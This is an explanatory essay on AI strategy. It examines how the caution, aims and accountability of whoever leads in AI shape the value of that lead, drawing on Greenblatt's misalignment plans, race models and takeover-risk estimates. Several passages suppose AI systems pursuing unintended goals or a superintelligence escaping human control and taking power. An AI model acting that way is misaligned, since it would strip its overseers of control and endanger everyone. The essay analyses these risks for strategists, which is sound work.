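# The intentions and trustworthiness of the leading AI actor as a strategic variable

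## Why it matters who leads in AI

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and others should handle the arrival of AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work. Much of it concerns who will build such AI first and how large their lead will be. The value of that lead can also depend on how careful the leading actor is and what it wants.

Suppose one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, with AI systems that can do nearly all the mental work people do, including research on the next generation of AI. A careful leader might spend nine months of that year finding out whether its systems behave as intended, and hold back a stronger version until it knows. A reckless leader might give that work three weeks and spend the rest of the year getting further ahead. It would finish the year with more powerful systems than the careful leader and less idea of what they will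 do. A power-seeking leader could be as thorough as the careful one, because it needs AI that obeys, and then use its systems to become too powerful for courts, voters or rivals to stop.

The *lead* is how far ahead, in time, the most advanced AI developer or country is of the next one. It is a year in all three cases. *Safety time* is the part of the lead that the leader spends on making AI safe. The careful leader spends nine months and the reckless one spends three weeks. The power-seeking leader may also spend nine months, but this does little to protect others from its abuse of power. A strategist who wants the front-runner to be further ahead, without asking which of these developers it resembles, relies on the *benign-leader assumption*, the unstated premise that whoever leads will be careful and will not abuse its power.

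Some writers treat the leader's willingness as a variable. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks scenarios by how much political will exists to deal with AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work. A lead secured by the US government gives one to three years, and a leading company that uses its own head start for safety work has two to nine months. In Plan D, willingness is the scarce resource, because hardly anyone in the institution is on board, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

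### Lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance

The value of a lead depends partly on *takeoff speed*, or how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If progress is slow, a rival one year behind has something like last year's product, and states and societies have time to adapt. The same lead matters more when progress is faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal about ten years of progress at the ordinary pace.

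The usual mechanism for a fast takeoff is AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning that once AI systems do most of the research, the pace of progress depends on how good the best system is at research. The developer with the best system therefore improves fastest, and a small gap widens on its own. For this reason, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner holds that a lead of months could be decisive, since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *The polarity problem* suggests, as a first approximation, that one power is likely to dominate if the first power-seeking AI system gains power quickly relative to the time before a second one appears.

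It is less clear whether a slower, "soft" takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, could have the same result. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that it could. A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reported an important flaw in one of the key arguments and proposed an improved version.

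The other standard variable is the *offense–defense balance*, or whether advanced AI makes attacking easier or harder than defending. If attack becomes easier, even a modest lead could let the leader do great damage. Rendall and colleagues list the main worries: new biological weapons, systems that find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that in computer security, strategic benefits have tended to go to the more aggressive actor, because attacks have brought only small penalties. Two leaders with identical tools could therefore get quite different results, depending on how aggressive they are.

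### Decisive strategic advantage and decisive action

The extreme case of these variables is *decisive strategic advantage*, which means having enough power to impose one's will on all rivals and keep doing so. The power has to last, because rivals have a reason to wait if it is temporary. How much power is enough depends on the situation. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

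Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that anyone can gain a decisive advantage through AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that a leader's AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. That would require a sudden break in the balance of power. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did, the leading country would not necessarily gain that military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that very advanced AI might overwhelm an opponent with today's systems but fail against one whose systems are only slightly behind. A lead of months could therefore be decisive only if takeoff is fast and produces military power before rivals catch up, steal the technology or attack.

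A leader with this much power could use it for very different ends. One is *decisive action*, a hard-to-reverse step that one actor takes to end the period of acute AI risk. Many writers call this a pivotal act. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined that phrase for the unilateral use of an aligned AI (one that does what its makers intend) to halt all competing projects. Amadori and colleagues describe how a leader might halt them by threat or military force, which would also cement its own dominance.

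A leader in AI could also practice *restraint*, a policy of not threatening its rivals' survival even when it has the power to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) develops the idea for the United States, because rivals who expect to lose their sovereignty might go to war to prevent it. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that decisive strategic advantage is possible, but their concern holds either way, since a government can act on a mistaken fear.

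### Caution, aims and accountability

A leader's trustworthiness covers at least three things. *Caution* is how much catastrophic risk it refuses to take for speed or gain. *Aims* are what it would do with decisive power. *Accountability* is how far others can monitor, correct or remove it. An actor can easily have one of these without the others, though people often speak as if they went together.

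A leader in AI can be both careful and tyrannical. Technical safety work protects the public from the AI itself, but does nothing to protect it from the AI's owner. A government might guard its laboratories closely, test each system for months and refuse to deploy anything its engineers do not understand. All of that would be good practice, but it would also give the government the tool a tyrant wants, an AI that reliably follows orders.

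A leader can also be well-meaning and reckless. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes a scenario in which the leader is 1 to 12 months ahead, leans towards proceeding, and is willing to run a large risk of AI takeover to improve its chances of winning. A leader with good aims could act this way. Good aims may even make the problem worse, because a developer convinced that its rivals would misuse the technology will see losing as very harmful, and can persuade itself to take risks that it would condemn in anyone else.

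Accountability matters most when the other two change. Patell and Guest borrow from international relations the idea that a state has a "type", meaning characteristics that outsiders cannot observe directly. Standard models treat the type as fixed, but new people take office and the same people come to want different things, perhaps especially as dominance comes within reach. Trusting a careful and decent leader whom nobody can remove therefore also means trusting that leader's successors. It also matters whom the leader answers to, because an electorate can hold its government to account at home while offering foreigners very little protection. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

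Whether the leader's aims, caution or accountability matters most depends on what one expects AI to do. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. Believers in *dominance* expect the first developer of superintelligence to control it and overpower everyone else, which makes that developer's aims the main issue. Those who expect *extinction* think humanity will probably lose control of such a system. If they are right, the leader's caution matters far more than its plans for the world. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that a superintelligence beyond human control could itself take the dominant position that states are competing for. The third camp expects *replacement*, in which AI takes over much human work without giving any one actor the means to defeat all the others. Its members still worry about concentrated power and mass manipulation, which makes accountability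 the most important factor.

### Three troubling kinds of leader

A reckless company is the familiar case of low caution. It may want nothing worse than profit, prestige or a place in history. It typically causes harm by accident, when it builds or releases a system that it cannot control or whose dangerous uses it has not understood, and that harm spreads well beyond its customers.

If an authoritarian state leads in AI, the main danger comes from its aims and lack of accountability. Such a state may avoid accidents and still bring about lasting repression. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that AI-driven surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Past regimes of this kind depended on many officials, informers and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order. A government that can replace those people with AI removes one of the usual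 ways such regimes end.

An ideological faction is a group that wants to remake the world according to its own doctrine. It might start with very little formal authority and then carry out a *power grab*, taking control of a state or the world without legitimate authority, for instance in a coup aided by AI systems. The danger is *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or set of values, becomes practically permanent. Repression can become locked in too, but a faction's distinctive danger is that it would lock in extreme values, including values that most people alive reject and that later generations could not revise.

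These labels describe behaviour, so they apply to any actor that behaves that way. An elected government can be reckless, a company can supply the tools of repression, and a faction can form inside either. The same questions apply to American, Chinese and corporate leaders.

### Who "the leader" is

Most writing on the subject uses "the leader" to mean sometimes a company and sometimes a country. Patell and Guest address this mismatch because their proposals concern the US government, while companies build the most advanced American systems. They give three reasons why the gap may matter less than it seems. First, the government can buy what it needs, and it has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Second, it may draw closer to the companies in future. Third, foreign governments may assume close ties whether or not they exist.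 Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

The leading AI actor's character is harder to judge when different organisations determine its caution and its aims. For example, a company's engineers may decide how carefully to test a system, while a defence ministry decides what to use it for. A few people control each organisation, such as a chief executive, a head of state or the handful of staff with unrestricted access to the strongest models. In a crisis, that small group may in practice be the leader.

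### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies lead in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) narrows the field further after Anthropic's stock-market listing, and sees OpenAI in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than before.

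The order among the leading AI companies changes quickly. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its general index on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, all ahead of Opus 5.5. The order also depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, though they rated it poor at software engineering.

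China is months behind the United States in AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the scores of publicly available closed models. On December 3 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the overall gap could grow to as much as nine months because export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. China also has far more AI developers than the United States. Gul counts dozens of firms with competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0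 entirely on Chinese chips. If a Chinese company takes the lead, it could be one that few people abroad are watching.

All of these gaps are shorter than the year in the opening example, and they compare only models the public can use. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than the published one, and outsiders cannot measure it directly.

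## How to find where a strategy assumes a benign leader

Many AI strategies name the actor that should lead and say how long its lead should be, but do not explain why that actor would use the lead well. The benign-leader assumption fills the place of the missing explanation. Four questions help a reader find it:

1. Who gains the lead?
2. What should the leader do with it?
3. What makes the leader do that?
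4. What happens if the leader does something else?

Suppose a strategist writes that American companies need to extend their lead over China by six months to have time to make AI safe. The strategist is assuming that the leading company will spend those months on safety work. If it spends them training a stronger model instead, the longer lead adds no time for safety. The assumption may still be right, perhaps because the law requires the work or because the company has delayed releases before. In that case, the strategist should state the reason so that others can check it.

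The actor most likely to gain the lead may not be the one the strategist hopes for. Rendall and colleagues point out that building human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. A policy that speeds up a whole country's AI industry could therefore put that country's least careful company in the lead.

Comparisons with a rival can also hide the assumption. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), the usual argument for racing is that if we do not build it, they will, and that would be worse. "They" can be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China, depending on who is speaking. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that the rival would be a worse leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for racing in the belief that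 one's rivals are less safe. Its example is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued that the company must race to the frontier to have the most leverage over the industry's safety standards. Several developers can believe this about one another, but at most one can be right.

A leader behaves well because of a motive or a constraint. A constraint should work even on a leader who would rather not comply, and it should last. Elections, courts and the threat of retaliation restrain governments today, but a decisive strategic advantage could weaken all of them, so a plan that gives the leader such an advantage cannot simply rely on them afterwards. A plan can also rely on the leader's good character, but this requires evidence, and that evidence would apply only to the people now in charge.

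If the leader doesn't act as the strategy assumes, the damage may be temporary or permanent. If a company wastes a three-month lead, a government or a competitor can still step in. If a government breaks its promises after disarming every rival, there may be nobody left to stop it.

It helps to ask the four questions separately about the leader's caution and its aims, because a plan can address one and not the other.

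### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt's ranking of plans by political will also has a Plan E, for a world with almost none.

| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time or resources for safety | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments | About ten years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort |
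| C | The leading company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handover to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power | Get safety research out of the AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Try to increase political will |

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of an AI policy think tank, describes Plan D as roughly today's world. In this scenario, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place.

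Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, and in 2026 raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. With that change, moving from Plan D to Plan A removes 58% of the risk instead of 84%.

Greenblatt's plans do not take a careful leader for granted, since Plans D and E describe what people can still do when the leader hardly cares. The plans are weaker on what would make a leader care more. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* criticises the framework for treating political will as fixed when advocates could try to raise it. Greenblatt advises concentrating on Plans C and D, so a great deal depends on the staff and leadership of AI companies.

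All of these percentages are for takeover by AI, so they leave out what the leader might do with AI it controls. Suppose Plan C works. The company uses its nine months well and now has the most capable AI in the world, which does what the company intends. If its chief executive then used that AI to seize control of a government, the result would still count as a success by this measure, because no AI took over. Greenblatt's plans are explicitly about misalignment risk, so this omission is not a mistake. But a strategist who treats 7% or 19% as the overall chance that things go badly is assuming a benign leader.

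Plan B raises the same problem between countries. In the version from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote, the United States fights China's AI effort, for example by sabotage, to gain time (summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, 2026). A government that can hold back every rival's AI has gained power over those rivals as well as time for safety work, and the takeover figures do not measure what it does with that power. The scenario's preferred plan does address aims, because the United States and China spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible, as Rodriguez and Cox describe.

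### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first. In his plan, which Amadori and colleagues quote, the United States offers China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that it will decisively win. The United States promises not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they accept safety norms and a ban on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know that they cannot win. An early offer would also avoid a tense standoff or a last-minute attempt at sabotage.

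This explains why China would accept such a deal, but it is less clear why the United States would keep it. Aschenbrenner predicts that militaries without superintelligence would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years, so China could do very little to enforce the promise of non-interference. The plan therefore depends on American restraint when the United States would have the least to lose by breaking the deal.

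A similar gap exists inside the United States. Aschenbrenner thinks whoever controls superintelligence will quite possibly be able to seize power from forces that lack it. Those forces would include American police and soldiers, unless they had it too. So it matters who in the United States can give the system orders. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the winner of such a race could even keep its own country stable.

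A supporter of this strategy can reasonably answer that the United States does not have to be benign, only better than the alternative, and Aschenbrenner takes China seriously as a competitor. This argument gives the United States a reason to stay ahead of China, but much less reason to want an advantage so large that nobody could correct the United States, unless the only other possibility is that China gets such an advantage.

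In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes that democracies take the lead as a group, a strategy often called "entente". Amadori and colleagues quote its aim, which is for democracies to become too strong for autocracies to undermine, conquer or sabotage. Democracies might then turn their superiority in AI "into a durable advantage". Amodei calls the optimistic result, in which democracies keep the upper hand, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

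A coalition is a better choice of leader, because its members can object to each other's plans. This protection is weaker if one member has nearly all of the advanced AI, as the United States does among democracies at the end of 2026. A lasting advantage is a harder problem. If it lasts for decades, it will pass to governments that nobody has yet elected, some of which may care little for democracy. The proposal therefore needs a way to keep the leading democracies democratic while AI makes their governments much more powerful.

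*Against racing to AGI* concludes that a national race to AGI is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's, because the race itself adds risks. That objection would hold even if the winner had excellent aims.

### Strategies that state the problem

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes much closer to passing the test. Barnett and Scher work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that puts a high probability on human extinction from AI. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them. In the "US National Project", which they base on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's writing, the US government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves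 companies mostly in charge. Under "Threat of Sabotage", great powers hold one another back by threatening to damage each other's projects.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers, including bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
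| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The separate column for lock-in means an American project could solve alignment and still end badly. Barnett and Scher list seven ways such a project might fail, and the last is "governance failure", with an authoritarian power grab as an example. They also include the opposite failure, in which people worry so much about abuse of power that they never use the superintelligence they built.

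How to make the project's leaders behave well is still an open question. Barnett and Scher ask how to ensure that the project has "explicitly benign goals", how it could be accountable to the public, and whether whistleblowers or outside verification could hold it to its commitments. They also note that changing course towards a halt might require people in power to give it up. These points come from a list of about 400 research questions, and Barnett and Scher do not endorse the project.

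Their preferred scenario also has a leader, because whoever operates a worldwide off switch for AI has a lot of power. They accept that the operator might abuse this power for authoritarian ends. They hope that careful design and enforcement by many countries would reduce the danger, but they still rate lock-in as a medium risk. They are also unsure whether leaving AI to many companies would spread power more evenly, because AI could produce massive inequality even with several developers, and anyone trying to seize control could still use extortion.

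MIRI's preference for stopping has not changed much since. Mowshowitz quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who doubts that the slowdown in *AI 2040* would work as written but thinks it might at least produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down.

Katzke and Futerman count war, loss of control, and the undermining of liberal democracy as the three main risks of a race to superintelligence. In their account, a democracy that enters the race to protect its political system could damage that system by racing.

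*Liberty by Design* favours an American lead but rejects the assumption that the leader will be benign. It tells readers to assume that the United States will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and to design institutions that would survive one. It calls for the country to modernise its government and military so that it remains the dominant superpower, while strengthening oversight. Americans may never be free again, it argues, if the country automates only its military and executive branch. This strategy clearly addresses what happens to Americans if the leader turns out badly, but people in other countries would need a different kind of protection.

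### Enmity in the Armstrong model

Mathematical models of an AI race make the same search easier, because anything that affects the result has to appear as a symbol. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an influential early example.

Several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

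The variable for intentions is *enmity*, *e*, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets a payoff of 1 − *e*. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the top of the range of possible capabilities. Each race it wins instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also runs more risk in the races it would have won anyway, and with *n* equal teams it wins one race in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

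*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. No team can then do better by changing its own safety level alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With two teams and μ = 1, maximum enmity gives a safety level of one half, and so a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to one half, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears.

In another version of the model, every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 at maximum enmity and 0.6 at half that enmity. Halving enmity from its maximum also lowers the overall risk for two teams with μ = 1 from about 67% to about 42%. A leader facing a less hostile rival can take more care with the same lead, because the rival is less willing to run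 risks to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust and agreeing on common aims would make the race safer. That is good advice if the teams dislike each other for poor reasons. But *e* measures only how much a team minds losing. A team might have a high *e* because it is jealous or because its rival really would enslave it, and the model doesn't distinguish between these cases. Persuading the team to worry less would reduce the risk of disaster in both, even though its fear is justified in the second.

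Every team also has the same enmity towards every other, so no winner in the model is worse than another. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could vary between pairs of teams. Even then, they would be calculating the chance of an AI disaster, so a tyrant's victory would count as safe if it caused no such disaster.

### Hostility in the Roussel model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build on this model to ask whether two self-interested states would ever stop developing superintelligence. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Four variables affect the choice:

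- The **capability gap** (Δ) is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The **winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0 to 1. It combines hostility between the states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how fast victory turns into military power.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a safe win worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
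- **Technological uncertainty** (σ) is how unsure the states are about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it.

If there is no catastrophe, the winning state gets 1 and the losing state gets 1 − W. In a catastrophe, each state suffers a loss of C. The risk of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15% if it raced.

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% from the range of estimates in surveys of AI researchers, which they warn are very uncertain. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on that scale. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The surveys were about advanced AI in general, so they do not show how much riskier racing is than pausing. Using a single figure also assumes that every racing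 state is equally cautious.

The model produces four "strategic worlds". In *Preemption*, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In *Trust*, each would pause if it were sure that the other would too. In *Safe Harmony*, both fear catastrophe so much that each pauses whatever the other does. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

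The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries between the worlds. Two evenly matched states with W = 1 and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) are in Preemption if C is below about 1.6, in Trust if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if C is higher. If one state is instead far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both choose the same policy, and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard races, which puts them in Subversion.

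Hostility matters because it raises W. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the evenly matched states leave Preemption once C reaches about 0.8, and both pause unconditionally once C exceeds 5.9. So if a leader can convince its rival that losing would be bearable, the rival has less reason to race. The model takes W as given, so it doesn't cover how a leader could do this.

W is also the same whoever wins. China loses exactly as much from a safe American victory as the United States loses from a safe Chinese one, and replacing a restrained winner with a brutal one changes nothing unless the modeler changes W for both countries. The loser also never gets less than 0, even under permanent foreign rule, while a catastrophe can be arbitrarily bad. Someone who thinks a global dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction therefore cannot express that view in this model when C is large.

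The winner's payoff of 1 also assumes that the whole country shares in the win. If a president won safely and used superintelligence to abolish elections, the state's payoff would still be 1. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as single rational actors, even though each contains many people playing games of their own. They suggest seven extensions to the model, but none makes W depend on who wins.

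### What the models leave out

Race models partly account for what a safe winner does to everyone else, as well as for whether disaster happens. Both *e* and W measure how bad a rival's safe victory is for the loser, and both change what the players do. In Roussel's model, the loss also counts directly in each state's payoff.

The complaint is fairer when applied to the models' purpose. Armstrong and colleagues report the chance of disaster, while Roussel and colleagues report when a pause is stable. Neither calculates how much harm a safe winner does, or lets that harm vary with the winner's character. Other work on AI races has a similar focus. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a trade-off between performance, which helps an actor win, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model in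 which a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. A firm may keep racing even when it expects advanced AI to do more harm than good, because staying out would not protect it. If it can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

A small change to Roussel's payoffs, giving each possible winner its own W, shows what a strategist can miss. In this example, a third country will not win the race itself but faces two possible winners. One is reckless but fairly decent. It races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and takes little from others, so its W is 0.2. The other is a careful tyrant that pauses until its AI is safe and then dominates everyone, so its W is 1.

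If a catastrophe is valued at −2, the third country can expect 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.38 from the reckless winner and 0 from the tyrant, so it should prefer the reckless one. If a catastrophe is valued at −5, the expected value of the reckless winner falls to −0.07, so the tyrant is slightly better. These values of W are invented, and a strategist would have to estimate them from evidence about the actors. The risk of catastrophe is the same in both calculations, so a model that included only that risk would rank the tyrant higher both times.

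## How to judge a leader's character from evidence

Outsiders can judge what a leading company or government would do with decisive power only by what it says and does now, and it knows they are watching. A leader that plans to abuse that power has a strong reason to seem trustworthy until it gains it.

Good behaviour is evidence of good character only if a bad leader would be less likely to behave the same way. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how difficult it is to send a signal without taking the action that goes with it.

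### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it matters whether evidence can be faked. Suppose that 70% of possible leaders are benign and the rest are malign, and that 95% of the benign ones and 90% of the malign ones say they have good intentions.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 leaders, 700 are benign, and 665 of them profess good intentions. Of the 300 malign leaders, 270 do the same. About 71% of the 935 leaders who profess good intentions are therefore benign, so hearing a leader profess them raises the probability that the leader is benign by only about one percentage point, from 70%.

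Suppose the leader gives an outside body the power to block its most advanced systems. Perhaps half of benign leaders would do this, but only 5% of malign ones. Out of 700 benign leaders and 300 malign ones, that makes 350 benign and 15 malign, so the probability that this leader is benign rises from 70% to about 96%. If the leader doesn't do it, the probability falls only to about 55%, because many benign leaders would also refuse.

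Evidence multiplies the odds that a leader is trustworthy by the rate at which trustworthy leaders produce it, divided by the rate at which untrustworthy leaders do. The odds start at 7 to 3. A profession of good intentions multiplies them by 95/90, or about 1.06, and the outside veto multiplies them by 10. Ten reassuring speeches count for little more than one, because a leader who gives one will almost certainly give the others.

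All of these rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because no leader has yet had decisive power through AI. The calculation is still useful because it requires a strategist to estimate how often a malign leader would do the same thing.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a good signal has to hurt a dishonest leader who sends it, but doesn't have to hurt an honest one. Admitting inspectors, for example, may do little harm to a company with nothing to hide but could ruin one with a secret project. The best-known ways for states to reassure each other tend to harm honest states too. Disarming makes a peaceful country easier to attack, so it may decide against it, and then it looks much like an aggressive one.

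A signal can also be consistent with more than one motive. A company that campaigns for strict controls on chip exports may fear misuse of AI, or it may want to hold back foreign competitors. Yoder notes that senders have an incentive to encourage the more flattering interpretation.

### Four kinds of evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake

| Evidence | How a malign leader could get around it | What it can show |
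|---|---|---|
| Stated values | Say what people want to hear | Very little, unless the statement is alarming |
| Published policies | Write vague rules, or change them later | What others can hold the leader to |
| Promises kept at a cost | Pay the cost because future power is worth more | What the leader will give up, at least at that price |
| Legal and institutional limits | Evade, capture or abolish them | What the leader can get away with, whatever its character |

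**Stated values** are weakest as evidence when they have conditions attached. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each of these calls depends on many companies in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause, so a company that never intended to stop could have made the same statement.

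Stated values can still be useful when they count against the leader. Few benign leaders would announce that they want to rule permanently, so an announcement like that deserves much more weight than a reassuring one.

**Published policies** are better evidence because outsiders can compare them with what the actor does. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

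The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These companies had made a public promise to the White House, but nobody had set up a way to check whether they kept it.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public documentation, and a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights may not have suited them. The scores therefore set a rough lower limit on what companies did. They also show how little an outsider can learn from a promise with no duty to report.

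Outsiders learn more from **promises kept at a cost**. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to refuse.

The episode also shows how narrow such evidence can be. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic had accepted real losses to keep its limits, but they permitted more than some people would have assumed.

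CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four types. A leader can *tie its hands* with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can accept *sunk costs* at the start, such as building large testing facilities. *Installment costs* come later, as when a government agrees to continuing verification of its AI systems. *Reducible costs*, such as investment in AI models that are easier to interpret, come up front but can be recovered over time.

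The most convincing evidence depends on whether one is judging a leader's caution or its aims. Spending on interpretable models is good evidence of caution but weak evidence of aims, since a would-be dictator needs reliable AI too. Ongoing verification is better evidence of aims if inspectors check how the leader uses its AI, because a power-seeking leader would have to keep hiding its plans from them.

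Sacrifices also become weaker evidence of good character as the stakes rise. A leader who expects to control the world in three years and needs a good reputation until then can easily accept losing a contract, even though the same loss would be serious for an ordinary business.

**Legal and institutional limits** are the hardest evidence to fake because they don't depend on the leader's sincerity. Days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Three proposals in Congress would go further and create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

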